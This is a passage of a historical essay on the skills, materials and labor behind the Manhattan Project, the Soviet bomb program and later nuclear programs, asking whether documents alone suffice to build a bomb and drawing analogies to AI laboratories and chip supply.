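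Supplies were harder to get, because other war programs wanted the same steel, copper and machine tools. The government rationed these by priority rating, and the project eventually had the highest. Even so, the Manhattan District, the Army organization in charge, lists substituting silver for copper among the ways it saved scarce materials. The Treasury lent more than 13,000 tons of silver for the magnets at Y-12. Silver was far more valuable than copper, but it was sitting in vaults, while copper was needed for shells. Silver could replace copper almost perfectly in the magnets, though only a government in wartime would have considered the expense.

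### Half a million workers

The project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, less than two years after the Army took it on. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, uses an official chart to put total hires at about 610,000 by the end of 1946, and estimates about 485,000 up to August 1945. These totals may double-count people who left and were rehired.

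The hiring total is so high because people kept leaving. Turnover among construction workers averaged 20% a month at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge. At 20%, a site that needs 40,000 builders has to hire 8,000 a month to stay the same size. Higher pay might not have helped much. Of the workers who resigned from construction at Hanford, 26% cited illness and 13% poor working conditions, while only 2% complained about wages.

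Hanford was finished anyway, which suggests that most individual builders were replaceable, even though builders as a group were hard to find. Turnover was lower among the people running the plants, at 6.6% a month at Oak Ridge. Many of them didn't need to understand the work. At Y-12, young women watched indicators and turned dials without knowing that they were separating uranium. Physicists and engineers had built enough of their skill into the machines for newcomers to operate them.

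According to the Manhattan District's official history of its personnel, chemists, physicists and laboratory technicians were as hard to find as the far larger numbers of workers with common skills. Some scientists asked for higher salaries than the District thought they were worth, and it paid them because the project couldn't succeed without them. This seems to be a sign of scarcity, though part of the increase compensated scientists for leaving academic life or matched what industry paid.

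Wartime pay is a poor measure of scarcity because the government controlled it. Any salary above $9,000 a year (roughly $170,000 today) needed approval from the under secretary of war and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. The workers the government took from other employers are a better guide. It borrowed electricians for 90 days at a time and made companies release machinists and toolmakers, even when the companies protested that they had urgent war work of their own. The project also asked draft boards to spare young scientists, and by August 1945 it had picked out more than 3,600 soldiers with scientific or technical training. So skilled tradespeople were scarce, as well as physicists.

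None of this created more experts. A top priority rating could bring a toolmaker to Oak Ridge in weeks, but another factory then had to do without one.

### The know-how inside the plants' budget

The Manhattan Project relied on expertise beyond the 4% of its budget most obviously spent on it. The 84% spent on material paid for factories of a kind that nobody had built before, and the companies that built them had to know how to organize such work.

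The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran Hanford. In October 1942, Groves tried to persuade its executives by telling them that no other company could do the job, according to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a history by the US Department of Energy. He had reason to flatter them, but DuPont did have an unusual record. It had designed and built its own factories since the nineteenth century. During the First World War it built an explosives plant near Nashville that could make 900,000 pounds of smokeless powder a day, along with a town for 30,000 workers. It had also recently learned to make nylon in a continuous process. The Nuclear Museum says Groves thought the company could apply the same ingenuity to plutonium.

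DuPont hesitated because it was already short of technical staff and a nuclear reactor was far outside its experience. Some of its best engineers spent a week reviewing the research at the University of Chicago, where physicists were designing the reactors. They thought regular production might be possible in 1945 on favorable assumptions, but that the odds were poor. DuPont accepted in December 1942 on condition that it had complete control, which put the Chicago physicists in a subordinate role and caused considerable friction at first. Hanford's first reactor started less than two years later.

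Part of the friction between DuPont's engineers and the physicists was about caution. The engineers had learned from chemical plants to expect problems, so they gave the reactors room for more fuel than the physicists' calculations called for. Soon after the first reactor started, it shut down because fission was producing a gas that absorbed neutrons. The engineers hadn't foreseen the gas, but the spare room allowed the operators to add enough fuel to keep the reactor going.

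DuPont also depended on other companies. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, quotes minutes of a June 1945 meeting at which Groves and other officials asked industrialists how long the Soviet Union would need to build similar plants. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, said that his company had worked with 10,000 to 15,000 others to finish Hanford on time. The head of Tennessee Eastman, which ran Y-12, said his plant needed special ceramics, vacuum tubes and stainless steels, among other things. K-25 took 12,000 construction drawings. These men had an interest in stressing industry's role, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, agreed with them. He told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

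The accounts hardly show what this know-how was worth. After the First World War, critics had called DuPont and other arms makers "merchants of death". The company feared new accusations of profiteering and refused any profit on the atomic project, so the government covered its costs and paid it a one-dollar fee. Anyone who judged scarcity by spending at Hanford would therefore pick the $390 million of concrete, steel and wages over DuPont's know-how.

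Spending on know-how is also hidden in AI laboratories' budgets. A laboratory that buys chips from Nvidia is partly paying for the skill of Nvidia's engineers and of the workers who make the chips. The laboratory doesn't need that skill itself, whereas the Manhattan Project had to build its own factories before it had any material to work with. Oak Ridge and Hanford are therefore more like the chip industry than like OpenAI or Anthropic.

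### Why physicists underestimated Los Alamos

Los Alamos was the part of the project most like an AI laboratory, because a few thousand specialists there worked with a very expensive input made elsewhere. The physicists who planned it expected that making this fissile material would be the hard part. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Eugene Wigner advised his fellow physicist Edward Teller not to go to Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy.

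Wigner was badly wrong. Los Alamos had more than 2,500 people by the end of the war, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had overlooked. Its staff included physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers in roughly equal numbers. The worst setback came in the summer of 1944, when tests showed that plutonium from reactors wouldn't work in the simple design the laboratory had planned to use. Oppenheimer reorganized the whole laboratory around a much harder design, mixing the disciplines in new groups that each had a particular problem to solve.

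For about a year, then, the plutonium bomb had a different bottleneck from the uranium bomb. Hanford was on its way to producing plutonium, but nobody knew how to use it in a bomb. If Los Alamos had failed to work this out, most of the $390 million spent on Hanford would have been wasted as far as the war was concerned. Los Alamos cost less than a fifth as much as Hanford, but the plutonium bomb depended on its staff, just as the 40,000 chips in the earlier example depended on ten engineers who were also a small part of the budget.

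Los Alamos was also cheap because it didn't pay to train its scientists. Universities in America and Europe had already done that.

### What the United States already had

The University of Washington's *Big Science* describes prewar American research in the physical sciences as largely bench-top work with almost no public money. Lawrence's cyclotron laboratory at Berkeley was an exception, and the Y-12 plant grew out of it. Y-12 used powerful magnets to steer streams of uranium, much as a cyclotron steers particles, so the project could draw on a decade of Berkeley's experience with magnets and vacuum leaks.

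Dennis suggests two other sources of skill. Almost every technically minded American man of that generation had built amateur radios, which taught him to solder, read circuit diagrams and find faults. And during the Depression, only very good or wealthy students could afford an advanced degree. Both ideas are plausible, but it is hard to tell how much either mattered, and the cost of a degree would also have kept out many good students who were poor.

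The project also gained from scientists who had fled fascism in Europe. Enrico Fermi, who had left Italy in 1938, led the team that achieved the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need much less uranium than people had thought. Their estimate was too low, and the Germans' was more accurate, but theirs convinced a British committee that a bomb was feasible. The British then helped persuade the doubtful Americans. Other countries had spent decades educating these scientists, and the United States got them within a few years because they were in danger. Higher salaries could not have had the same effect.

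Groves, an Army engineer who had just overseen the construction of the Pentagon, was another prewar asset. Wellerstein finds it plausible that he was the most indispensable person on the project, because he kept expanding and speeding up the work after setbacks and bullied anyone who stood in his way. He could expand the work quickly partly because the Army Corps of Engineers already knew how to sign contracts, buy land and house workers on a huge scale.

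Comparing countries helps to show which of these assets mattered most. Britain had the physicists and saw the possibility first, but its scientists thought the project would be a serious risk for a country already stretched by war, and more feasible for the United States. This suggests that Britain lacked industrial capacity. Germany is a weaker test because its army decided in 1942 not to try to build a bomb, expecting the war to end before one could be ready. Wellerstein thinks German scientists weren't far behind in their understanding and that the country never came close to turning it into an industry, but we can't tell whether German industry would have managed it if the army had decided to try.

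The Manhattan Project had about three years, which was too short to train a new generation of physicists or build another company like DuPont, so it had to recruit existing ones. American money and priority ratings were enough to provide buildings, electricity, tens of thousands of trained operators and a laboratory in the desert in that time.

DuPont's know-how was still hard to replace years after Hanford started running. The company asked to leave in September 1945 and General Electric took over the following year, which showed that another large company could operate the plants. But when the government wanted a new generation of reactors in 1950, it went back to DuPont, even though the government owned Hanford and the patent rights from the project. DuPont agreed to consider the job only if it had full responsibility for the reactors and President Truman confirmed in a letter that they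 were important to national security.

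## Why did the Soviet Union need four years when it had the American design?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It was nearly a copy of the Nagasaki bomb, which spies had described to Moscow in detail in 1945. Soviet scientists had the design almost from the start, so they must have spent most of the four years on work other than designing the bomb.

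The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) describes the main stages of the Soviet bomb program. Stalin approved a research project on September 28, 1942, but Holloway, a leading historian of the program, estimates that it still had only about 1,000 people, or fewer, in early 1945. Stalin turned it into a crash program on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. A small research reactor started in December 1946, and a large one for making plutonium followed on June 10, 1948.

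The Soviet program therefore took 34 months to get its large reactor running and another 14 to test a bomb. The Americans started Hanford's first reactor about 21 months after DuPont agreed to build the site, and tested their first bomb about ten months later. Most of the extra time in the Soviet program came before it could make plutonium in quantity.

The delay surprised the Soviet leaders. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, had first aimed for a bomb in 1947, and Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date.

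### Physicists and spies

The Soviet Union had plenty of able physicists. In 1932 Abram Ioffe set up a department of nuclear physics at his institute in Leningrad, and Kurchatov soon took it over. Shamberg (2001) adds in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that the city had Europe's first cyclotron and that several Soviet physicists had worked in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge. One of them, Yuli Khariton, later ran the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos. By 1941 he and Yakov Zeldovich had calculated, without help from spies, that about 10 kilograms of fissile material would be enough for a bomb.

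The German invasion in June 1941 stopped this work. That October, a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report that a bomb was feasible and would need only about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. The German army was approaching Moscow and Beria suspected a trap, so nobody acted on the report for almost a year. When Kurchatov finally read it in late 1942, he saw at once that good physicists had written it. The report was of little use until someone who could judge it was allowed to see it.

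The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944. He described the plutonium bomb and warned that plutonium from reactors gives off stray neutrons, which would ruin a simple design. History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, a review of a book about him, cites an estimate that he saved the Soviet Union six months to two years.

The stolen design could save time only if the Soviet Union would otherwise have had plutonium before it knew how to build a bomb with it. Los Alamos had needed about a year to design around the problem with reactor plutonium. Soviet scientists had no reactor until December 1946. If they had found the problem in their first tiny samples in 1947, they could have redesigned the bomb while they waited for the large reactor, and Fuchs's information would have saved them little time. If they had found it only after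 that reactor started in June 1948, the redesign might have delayed the test by a year or more.

Soviet scientists still had to repeat much of the work. Kurchatov couldn't reveal where his information came from, so many of his staff thought another Soviet group was working on the same problems. They had to check the results themselves. Some were upset to learn decades later how much had come from spies. They accepted that intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but pointed out that they still had to answer many questions themselves.

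### Where the uranium came from

In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough uranium. The historian Michael Gordin reports in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that General Groves had gained control of 97% of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo, through the Combined Development Trust.

Kurchatov's laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000). The research reactor needed 46 tons of uranium and the plutonium reactor 150. The secret police also had 430 tons of ore, but ore from one of the main prewar mines had contained between 0.14 and 4.52% uranium oxide. Even at the top of that range, 430 tons would have yielded only about 19 tons of oxide.

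*Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) traces the uranium shortage to the 1917 revolution. The new government suppressed the private prospectors who had found the country's first uranium, and left the search to scientists. To get money for prospecting, the scientists needed a practical use for uranium, which they couldn't find without more of it. The known deposits were poor, and extracting uranium from them cost ten times as much as extracting any other metal. A large search in 1943 and 1944 found nothing new. Beria then took over the mines and put prisoners to work in them, but the ore was still poor.

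Germany had the uranium that the Soviet program needed. In May 1945 about 40 Soviet atomic scientists went there to look for materials and experts, even though the Soviet Union's only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. Khariton and a colleague, Isaak Kikoin, learned from a factory's records that a company had shipped several hundred tons of uranium. They had one of the company's managers arrested, and after a night in military counterintelligence custody he said the uranium was in a town called Neustadt. About 20 towns had that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. The two physicists found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in the tenth town they searched, stored in barrels at a leather tannery.

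Another team found nearly 100 tons at a plant north of Berlin that belonged to the Auer company, Germany's main producer of uranium. Kurchatov put the total at 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds, enough to fuel both reactors. According to Khariton, Kurchatov believed this saved a year.

That estimate fits the dates. Prospectors found large deposits on the German side of the border with Czechoslovakia in 1946, and the main Soviet uranium plant opened a workshop for rich imported ore in the first half of 1947. Without the captured stock, the research reactor would probably have had to wait for that ore.

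Oleynikov thinks that German resources, including equipment and expertise, saved the Soviet Union up to five years. He supposes it would otherwise have needed about ten years, as American intelligence had expected. But American intelligence was wrong about much else in the program, so its forecast is weak evidence that the saving was so large.

The United States had tried to keep German uranium out of Soviet hands. American bombers attacked the Auer plant, and American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area about to become part of the Soviet zone. The monopoly hurt the Soviet program, but it covered only the uranium people had already found. Few people had looked for uranium before the war because it had little use except as a yellow pigment, and it turned out to be fairly common. Controls on AI chips don't have this particular weakness, because advanced chips have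 to be manufactured.

### German know-how in uranium metal

A reactor needs very pure uranium metal, because even traces of some other elements absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The Soviet Union had made its first kilogram of the metal only in the fall of 1944. The company Auer had made it for the German wartime program, and its chief scientist, Nikolaus Riehl, had been born in St. Petersburg and spoke fluent Russian. In May 1945, two Soviet physicists in the uniforms of secret police colonels asked him to come to Berlin for a few days, and he did not get home for ten years.

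Riehl and his small group set up uranium production in an old munitions factory at Elektrostal, east of Moscow, with equipment from Auer. They first purified the uranium by the method they knew, repeated crystallization, which was slow. Then Riehl read about a better method, which used ether, in the Smyth Report, the American government's published account of the Manhattan Project. Two of his chemists quickly worked out how to use it, ordered the equipment from a German ceramics factory, and had the process ready by June 1946. Anyone could read the report, but it was much more useful to people who had already spent years purifying uranium.

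Riehl's memory of the old factory may also have helped. In November 1946, the uranium at Elektrostal contained almost a hundred times the permitted amount of boron, which absorbs neutrons. Riehl recalled that Auer had kept its uranium oxide in a shed where it had once stored boric acid, and that the secret police had scraped the oxide off the floor along with some dirt. According to another account, the source was a bad batch of graphite from a Moscow factory. If Riehl was right, no blueprint would have helped the plant find the cause.

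The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) estimated that his group probably sped up uranium metal production by six to twelve months. It found no direct German contribution to weapon design or plutonium production. The estimate may be too high. The CIA noted that Soviet groups worked on the same problems in parallel and seldom shared their results with the Germans, so the returning Germans may not have known how much the Soviet groups could have done alone.

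Soviet scientists also improved Riehl's process. One suggested using a different uranium compound in the step that produces the metal, and a Soviet factory supplied a better furnace. By 1950 the plant had nearly 10,000 workers and no longer needed him. His know-how stayed scarce for only a few years because his Soviet colleagues learned it by working with him.

### Industry and labor

The war had destroyed much of Soviet industry, and the program took what it could from Germany. Before 1945, physicists had to pass a single electrical meter from one laboratory to another. For almost five years afterward, nearly all the electronic components in the atomic program came from Germany. Planes carried calcium for the uranium plant from a German chemical works until a Soviet plant could start making it. The control board at the test site had 200 relays from a factory that had made parts for V-2 missiles.

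Even with captured equipment, trouble with the first reactor delayed the Soviet Union's plutonium. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the reactor was closed for a year, but the shutdown was probably shorter, since the bomb was ready only 14 months after the reactor started.

Uranium enrichment went worse. Spies had supplied blueprints of the gas diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium by passing it as a gas through porous barriers. The Soviet version opened in 1948 with 6,200 machines, but at first it produced nothing. Its bearings fitted too tightly to expand as they warmed up, and moisture turned the gas into a powder that stuck to the equipment. Workers replaced nearly 5,000 leaking compressors. Even then, the plant could enrich uranium to only 75%, but a bomb needed about 90%. The Soviet Union got its first highly enriched uranium in 1951. If it had done so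 sooner, its first test would have been of a uranium bomb.

The labor force was enormous. Official figures for 1951, which Holloway cites, put it at more than 600,000:

- about 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany
- more than 100,000 mined or prospected for it in the Soviet Union
- more than 200,000 worked in construction
- about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and plants.

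The total is about five times the Manhattan Project's peak, though the American figure probably leaves out the miners in the Congo, and the Soviet figures date from two years after the first test. Still, about half of the Soviet workers were prospecting for or mining uranium. If ore contains a tenth as much uranium, miners have to dig ten times as much ore for the same amount of uranium, and the Soviet Union partly made up for its poor ore by using more labor.

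Many of the builders were prisoners, Holloway (2004) notes in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, his review of a book by Arkadii Kruglov, who had worked in the industry. *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, in The Moscow Times, describes secret camps, created for the project, that held Soviet prisoners of war and civilians who had returned from forced labor in Germany. Kruglov also shows how the rush harmed workers' health and the environment.

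### What Americans expected

American forecasts ranged from two years to never. Gordin collected many of them, including these:

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Expected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950 to 1965 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965 |
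| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | at least 4 years, perhaps more than 20 | 1952 to after 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | 2 to 5 years | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

Groves's long estimates came partly from the industrialists who had built his plants. In May 1945 he telephoned G. W. Read, a senior official at DuPont, which had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow. Houghton quotes Read's complaint that Soviet workers there had let machinery "pound itself to death". Read thought the Soviets wouldn't live long enough to build a similar plant, even with the American plans.

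At the meeting with industrialists the next month, DuPont's Walter Carpenter said a plant like Hanford would take the Soviet Union at least four or five years, even with the basic plans. He expected the main difficulty to be a shortage of skilled labor and technicians. James Rafferty of Union Carbide thought a gas diffusion plant would take at least ten years without American knowledge, including five to develop the barriers.

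Both men were too pessimistic. The Soviets started their plutonium reactor three years after Carpenter spoke and produced highly enriched uranium about six years after Rafferty spoke. But both men were right that these plants would be hard to build, and Rafferty hadn't assumed that the Soviets would have the Oak Ridge blueprints.

Groves went further in a June 1948 magazine article, arguing that the Soviet Union couldn't have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent it complete blueprints at the end of the war. The Soviet Union tested one 14 months after the article. Houghton thinks Groves assumed that the Soviets would have to do everything the American way.

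The intelligence analysts had less reason to be so confident. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reproduced by the Atomic Archive, mentions that in 1947 the highest Soviet authority was worried about the lack of progress. That was true, but it may have encouraged the analysts to expect a long delay. They had also recently learned that the Soviet Union had more uranium than they had thought. According to the National Security Archive, they still didn't know how deeply spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project.

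Their forecast might have been reasonable for a program without outside help. By the highest estimates, Fuchs saved the Soviet program two years, the captured uranium one and Riehl's group one. If these savings added up, the bomb would have come in 1953 without this help, the year the CIA thought most likely. But the savings probably overlap, because Soviet scientists could design the bomb while others prepared the uranium, and a plant without enough uranium would have gained little from Riehl's faster methods.

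### Why the physicists came closer

Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and knew how good they were. Groves knew that making the fissile material was harder than the physics, and he also knew about his secret near-monopoly of uranium. Gordin finds that people with more secret information generally gave longer estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need, which were further from the truth.

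Yet Gordin thinks Groves had named the right obstacles. A shortage of uranium, ruined industry and civilian needs slowed the Soviet program most. Groves hadn't allowed for what Stalin was willing to do about them. Stalin could take factories from Central and Eastern Europe, search Central Asia for uranium, and put the bomb ahead of an impoverished population without facing unrest. In Gordin's view, the physicists' estimate held up better because terror could speed up every part of the work except the physics.

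Gordin's explanation needs some qualification, because the physics was mostly ready before the plutonium and so didn't set the date of the test. The physicists' predictions were closer because Stalin forced the industrial work into roughly the time they had allowed for the whole project. They were also partly lucky. Gordin points out that people meant different things by "five years", such as the time to a working reactor or to a stockpile of bombs. Many also kept repeating the number as the years passed, so their predicted date kept moving back.

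Terror wasn't enough to solve the uranium problem either. Beria's prisoners were already working in the mines in 1944, but the country was still desperately short of uranium the following spring. The shortage eased only after the Red Army occupied places with better supplies. Without that territory, even a leader as ruthless as Stalin might have waited much longer.

### How determination changed the bottleneck

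The Soviet program before and after Hiroshima suggests how much determination mattered. Kurchatov and Khariton were already working on the bomb in 1943 and had received a great deal of intelligence, but in almost three years the project grew to no more than about 1,000 people. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more for the main laboratory, including support staff. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to spare any expense. Three years and seven months later, the Soviet Union had a bomb. Stalin's new priorities explain only part of the difference, because the end of the war also freed workers and opened Germany to the search teams.

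Groves was judging what the Soviet economy could manage under fairly normal conditions. From that he could estimate the resources a bomb would take, but not whether Stalin would commit them. When a government is willing to take builders, machines and food from everything else, a shortage that would stop an ordinary program may only increase what the rest of the economy has to give up. Fear probably helped keep people working too. Soviet scientists used to tell a story, almost certainly untrue, that Beria had a list of who would be shot if the test failed.

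But Stalin couldn't speed everything up by demanding it. He had the American design, the country's best physicists and hundreds of thousands of workers, and the bomb still came two years after Kurchatov's first target. The engineers had to learn how to run a large reactor by running one, and threats couldn't stop the uranium gas from corroding their pipes.

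## Could a country build a bomb from documents alone?

Spies gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb, and copying it still took four years. But the country also had to find uranium and build an industry, so the delay doesn't show how much necessary skill was missing from the documents. If documents contain all the other knowledge needed, a government that gets fissile material without building that industry, such as by buying or stealing it, could have a bomb soon afterward.

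MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that documents alone aren't enough to build a bomb. They concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the world would in an "important (though qualified) sense" have uninvented them.

### The argument for uninvention

Their argument, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, goes roughly like this:

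1. If documents contained all the necessary knowledge, anyone who had them and the fissile material could build a bomb fairly easily, and the copy would match the original.
2. If the work also takes tacit knowledge, newcomers will have to solve practical problems that the first builders already solved, and their copy will probably differ from the original.
3. The history of nuclear programs and the designers' own accounts suggest that the work does take tacit knowledge.
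4. Tacit knowledge lasts only while people practice it and teach it. If nobody designed or made nuclear weapons for two generations, it might disappear.
5. People could still build a bomb after that, but they would have to reinvent much of it, even with complete archives.

Part of the evidence is that the physicists badly underestimated how many people Los Alamos would need. The first plan for the laboratory, in 1942, had room for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The engineering problems there showed that knowing physics wasn't enough. The missing knowledge may not have been tacit, though, since some of it could have come from textbooks in other fields. MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt this but can't rule it out.

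They also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s, designers relied on simulation programs with up to a million lines of code, but they said the programs didn't contain everything they knew. The programs left out parts of the physics, and a prediction within 25% of the measured result counted as pretty good. Designers needed judgment to know which results to trust, and they developed it by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing how tests turned out. One designer had tried to put all he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

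A new bomb designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Dennis also says training takes ten years, even for an excellent astrophysicist, and thinks the United States had only 50 people at this level at the height of the Cold War. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees gave a higher peak of about 80 around 1976, falling to between 50 and 70 by the late 1980s.

Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to stress their own judgment, because a ban would look riskier if computers couldn't replace testing. But the minority who favored a ban didn't deny that judgment mattered, and the computer specialists didn't claim their programs were enough. An earlier pause in testing, from 1958 to 1961, also supports the designers' view. Staff came to trust the programs more during those years, especially younger staff whose senior colleagues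 had left. Then a test showed that they had severely underestimated how aging affected some weapons.

A more serious objection is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with small margins for error. Simpler and larger weapons tolerate larger errors, so these designers' experience may be a poor guide to what a country needs for its first bomb.

### Programs that tried to copy

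MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology of the first five nuclear powers gives some idea of how much the later ones gained from the earlier ones.

| Country | Program began | First test | Years | Contact with people who had already designed a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | none existed |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | no |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | no |
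| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | no |

All four later programs took longer than the first, even though their scientists knew that a bomb was possible. This fits the argument, but each country also had to make its own fissile material, and none was as rich as the United States.

Britain should have had the easiest time, because more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Congress ended the collaboration in 1946, and the British had to leave their written records behind. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating most of Los Alamos's work. Klaus Fuchs was especially helpful because he remembered the details exceptionally well from spying for the Soviet Union.

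The manual saved them much less work than they had hoped. They could list the parts of the bomb, but they often didn't know how to make them, because the group hadn't taken part in every area of the work. They also had to repeat experiments whose detailed results were still in New Mexico. In 1944, planners had expected to need fewer than 400 people for research on reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952, the program had more than 5,000 staff, not counting its industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone.

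A lack of skill explains only part of the five years. Other government bodies resisted releasing skilled staff, and Britain had less to spend on fissile material. The British bomb also differed from the American one partly by choice, because the British wanted to finish assembling it in flight and decided this would be unsafe with the American design.

A case inside the United States separates know-how from material more clearly. In September 1952, the government opened a second weapons laboratory in Livermore, California. It could use the national stock of fissile material, and staff with the right clearance could read Los Alamos's diagrams and data. But few of Livermore's staff had designed a nuclear weapon before, and relations between the two laboratories were poor, which made it hard to learn from Los Alamos staff in person.

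Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's first two tests, on March 31 and April 11, 1953, failed. The laboratory's history quotes a young engineer who saw only "a small speck of light on the horizon" at the first one. More than half of the tower that held the device was still standing afterward. A third test, in 1954, produced about a tenth of the expected power. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

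Livermore, though, was trying to be a "new ideas" laboratory rather than to copy Los Alamos, so it chose unfamiliar designs and tested one within seven months of opening. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all seem to have succeeded at their first attempt, three of them without help from anyone who had designed a bomb before. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this counts against a strong version of their view. A careful team with several years to prepare could apparently build a first bomb without such help. Livermore's staff had trouble judging which new designs would work, much as AI laboratories do with their next models.

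Pakistan may be the closest case to a direct test of whether a country can build a bomb from documents. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested. Pakistan reportedly still needed several years to master one part of the design. One official said that having a design doesn't mean a country can build the bomb on the first try.

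Dennis cites news reports that China also gave Pakistan enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and he thinks the gift barely sped up the program. If these reports are right, Pakistan had the documents and the material but still lacked the skill to use them quickly. But the evidence comes from officials and journalists, and nobody knows how long Pakistan would have taken without the design.

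Tacit knowledge seems to matter less when a country moves on from atomic bombs to hydrogen bombs, which are far more powerful. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb. Three of the four countries known to have followed it were faster, and China took only three years. All four knew by then that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and each had a laboratory with experience of nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge may be more important for a country's first bomb than for later ones.

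### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore began an experiment to test whether a small country could design a bomb from published sources. The National Security Archive (2025) describes it using heavily censored government records. The laboratory chose two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and a third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965. They knew little about nuclear weapons and had to avoid all classified information.

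After about three person-years of work, they had a design that a machine shop could apparently have followed. A Livermore weapons designer later told them the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang," comparable to the one at Hiroshima.

James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the report, ranked the three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew that a bomb could work and could read what others had published since 1945 on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors.

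However, they could use the laboratory's computers as well as a library. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and real bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). A small country would have had to build the equipment, run the test, and work out for itself whether a strange result came from a bad design or a bad measurement.

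The organizers did try to keep the experts from revealing their judgment in other ways. The three could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression would give anything away.

Nautilus concludes that access to plutonium and uranium, rather than scientific know-how, limits a country. On cost, the experiment supports this. Its planners estimated that the plants for making plutonium would cost about $60 million to build and roughly $10 million a year to run, while the design took only the time of three young physicists.

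But nobody built the bomb, so the experiment couldn't show whether a small country had the skill to make one. The planners assumed that the country would have explosives plants, workshops and laboratories. Livermore's 1953 devices had also seemed good enough on paper to build. Frank himself told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on.

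MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the world could not completely uninvent the bomb. People would still know that a bomb was possible, and they could learn some of the skills in civilian nuclear power or other industries. A group with stolen material might also build a crude bomb by taking shortcuts.

Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that building a bomb from documents alone would be fairly easy. He later put his name to a more cautious analysis, which gave more weight to the range of experts and practical experience needed. Nobody is known to have tried it, but Mackenzie and Spinardi note that South Africa's relatively small program took some shortcuts.

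### The exodus that never happened

If new programs need experienced weapons designers to teach them, the collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 should have given them a chance to hire some. Western governments feared this, and the United States paid for projects to give former weapons scientists peaceful work. Carrigan points out that the feared mass exodus never came, even though Libya, North Korea and Pakistan all had weapons programs at the time. Many scientists left for Western countries instead. The American projects made slow progress, so they probably don't explain why so few went elsewhere. Dennis mentions one apparent exception, a former Soviet weapons scientist who seems to have taught engineers in Iran.

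Carrigan finds that successful programs nearly always relied on their own citizens, often after sending some of them abroad for training. South Africa sent young scientists to civilian nuclear laboratories in the United States and Europe. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory, and at least one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. By 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites, while Western governments were still watching for Russians going to Iran.

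So experience did matter, but countries could get much of it from civilian programs. This is a bit like Moonshot's founder earning his doctorate in Pittsburgh before starting a company in China.

Countries can also learn from their own mistakes. Carrigan gives the example of Iran's centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Many of them broke apart before engineers discovered that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving enough sweat on them to unbalance the machines. Someone with experience could have warned them on the first day. Without that person, Iran lost some centrifuges and probably a few weeks. Once the engineers knew the cause, they could write it down in one sentence, so some knowledge that looks tacit may just not have been written down yet.

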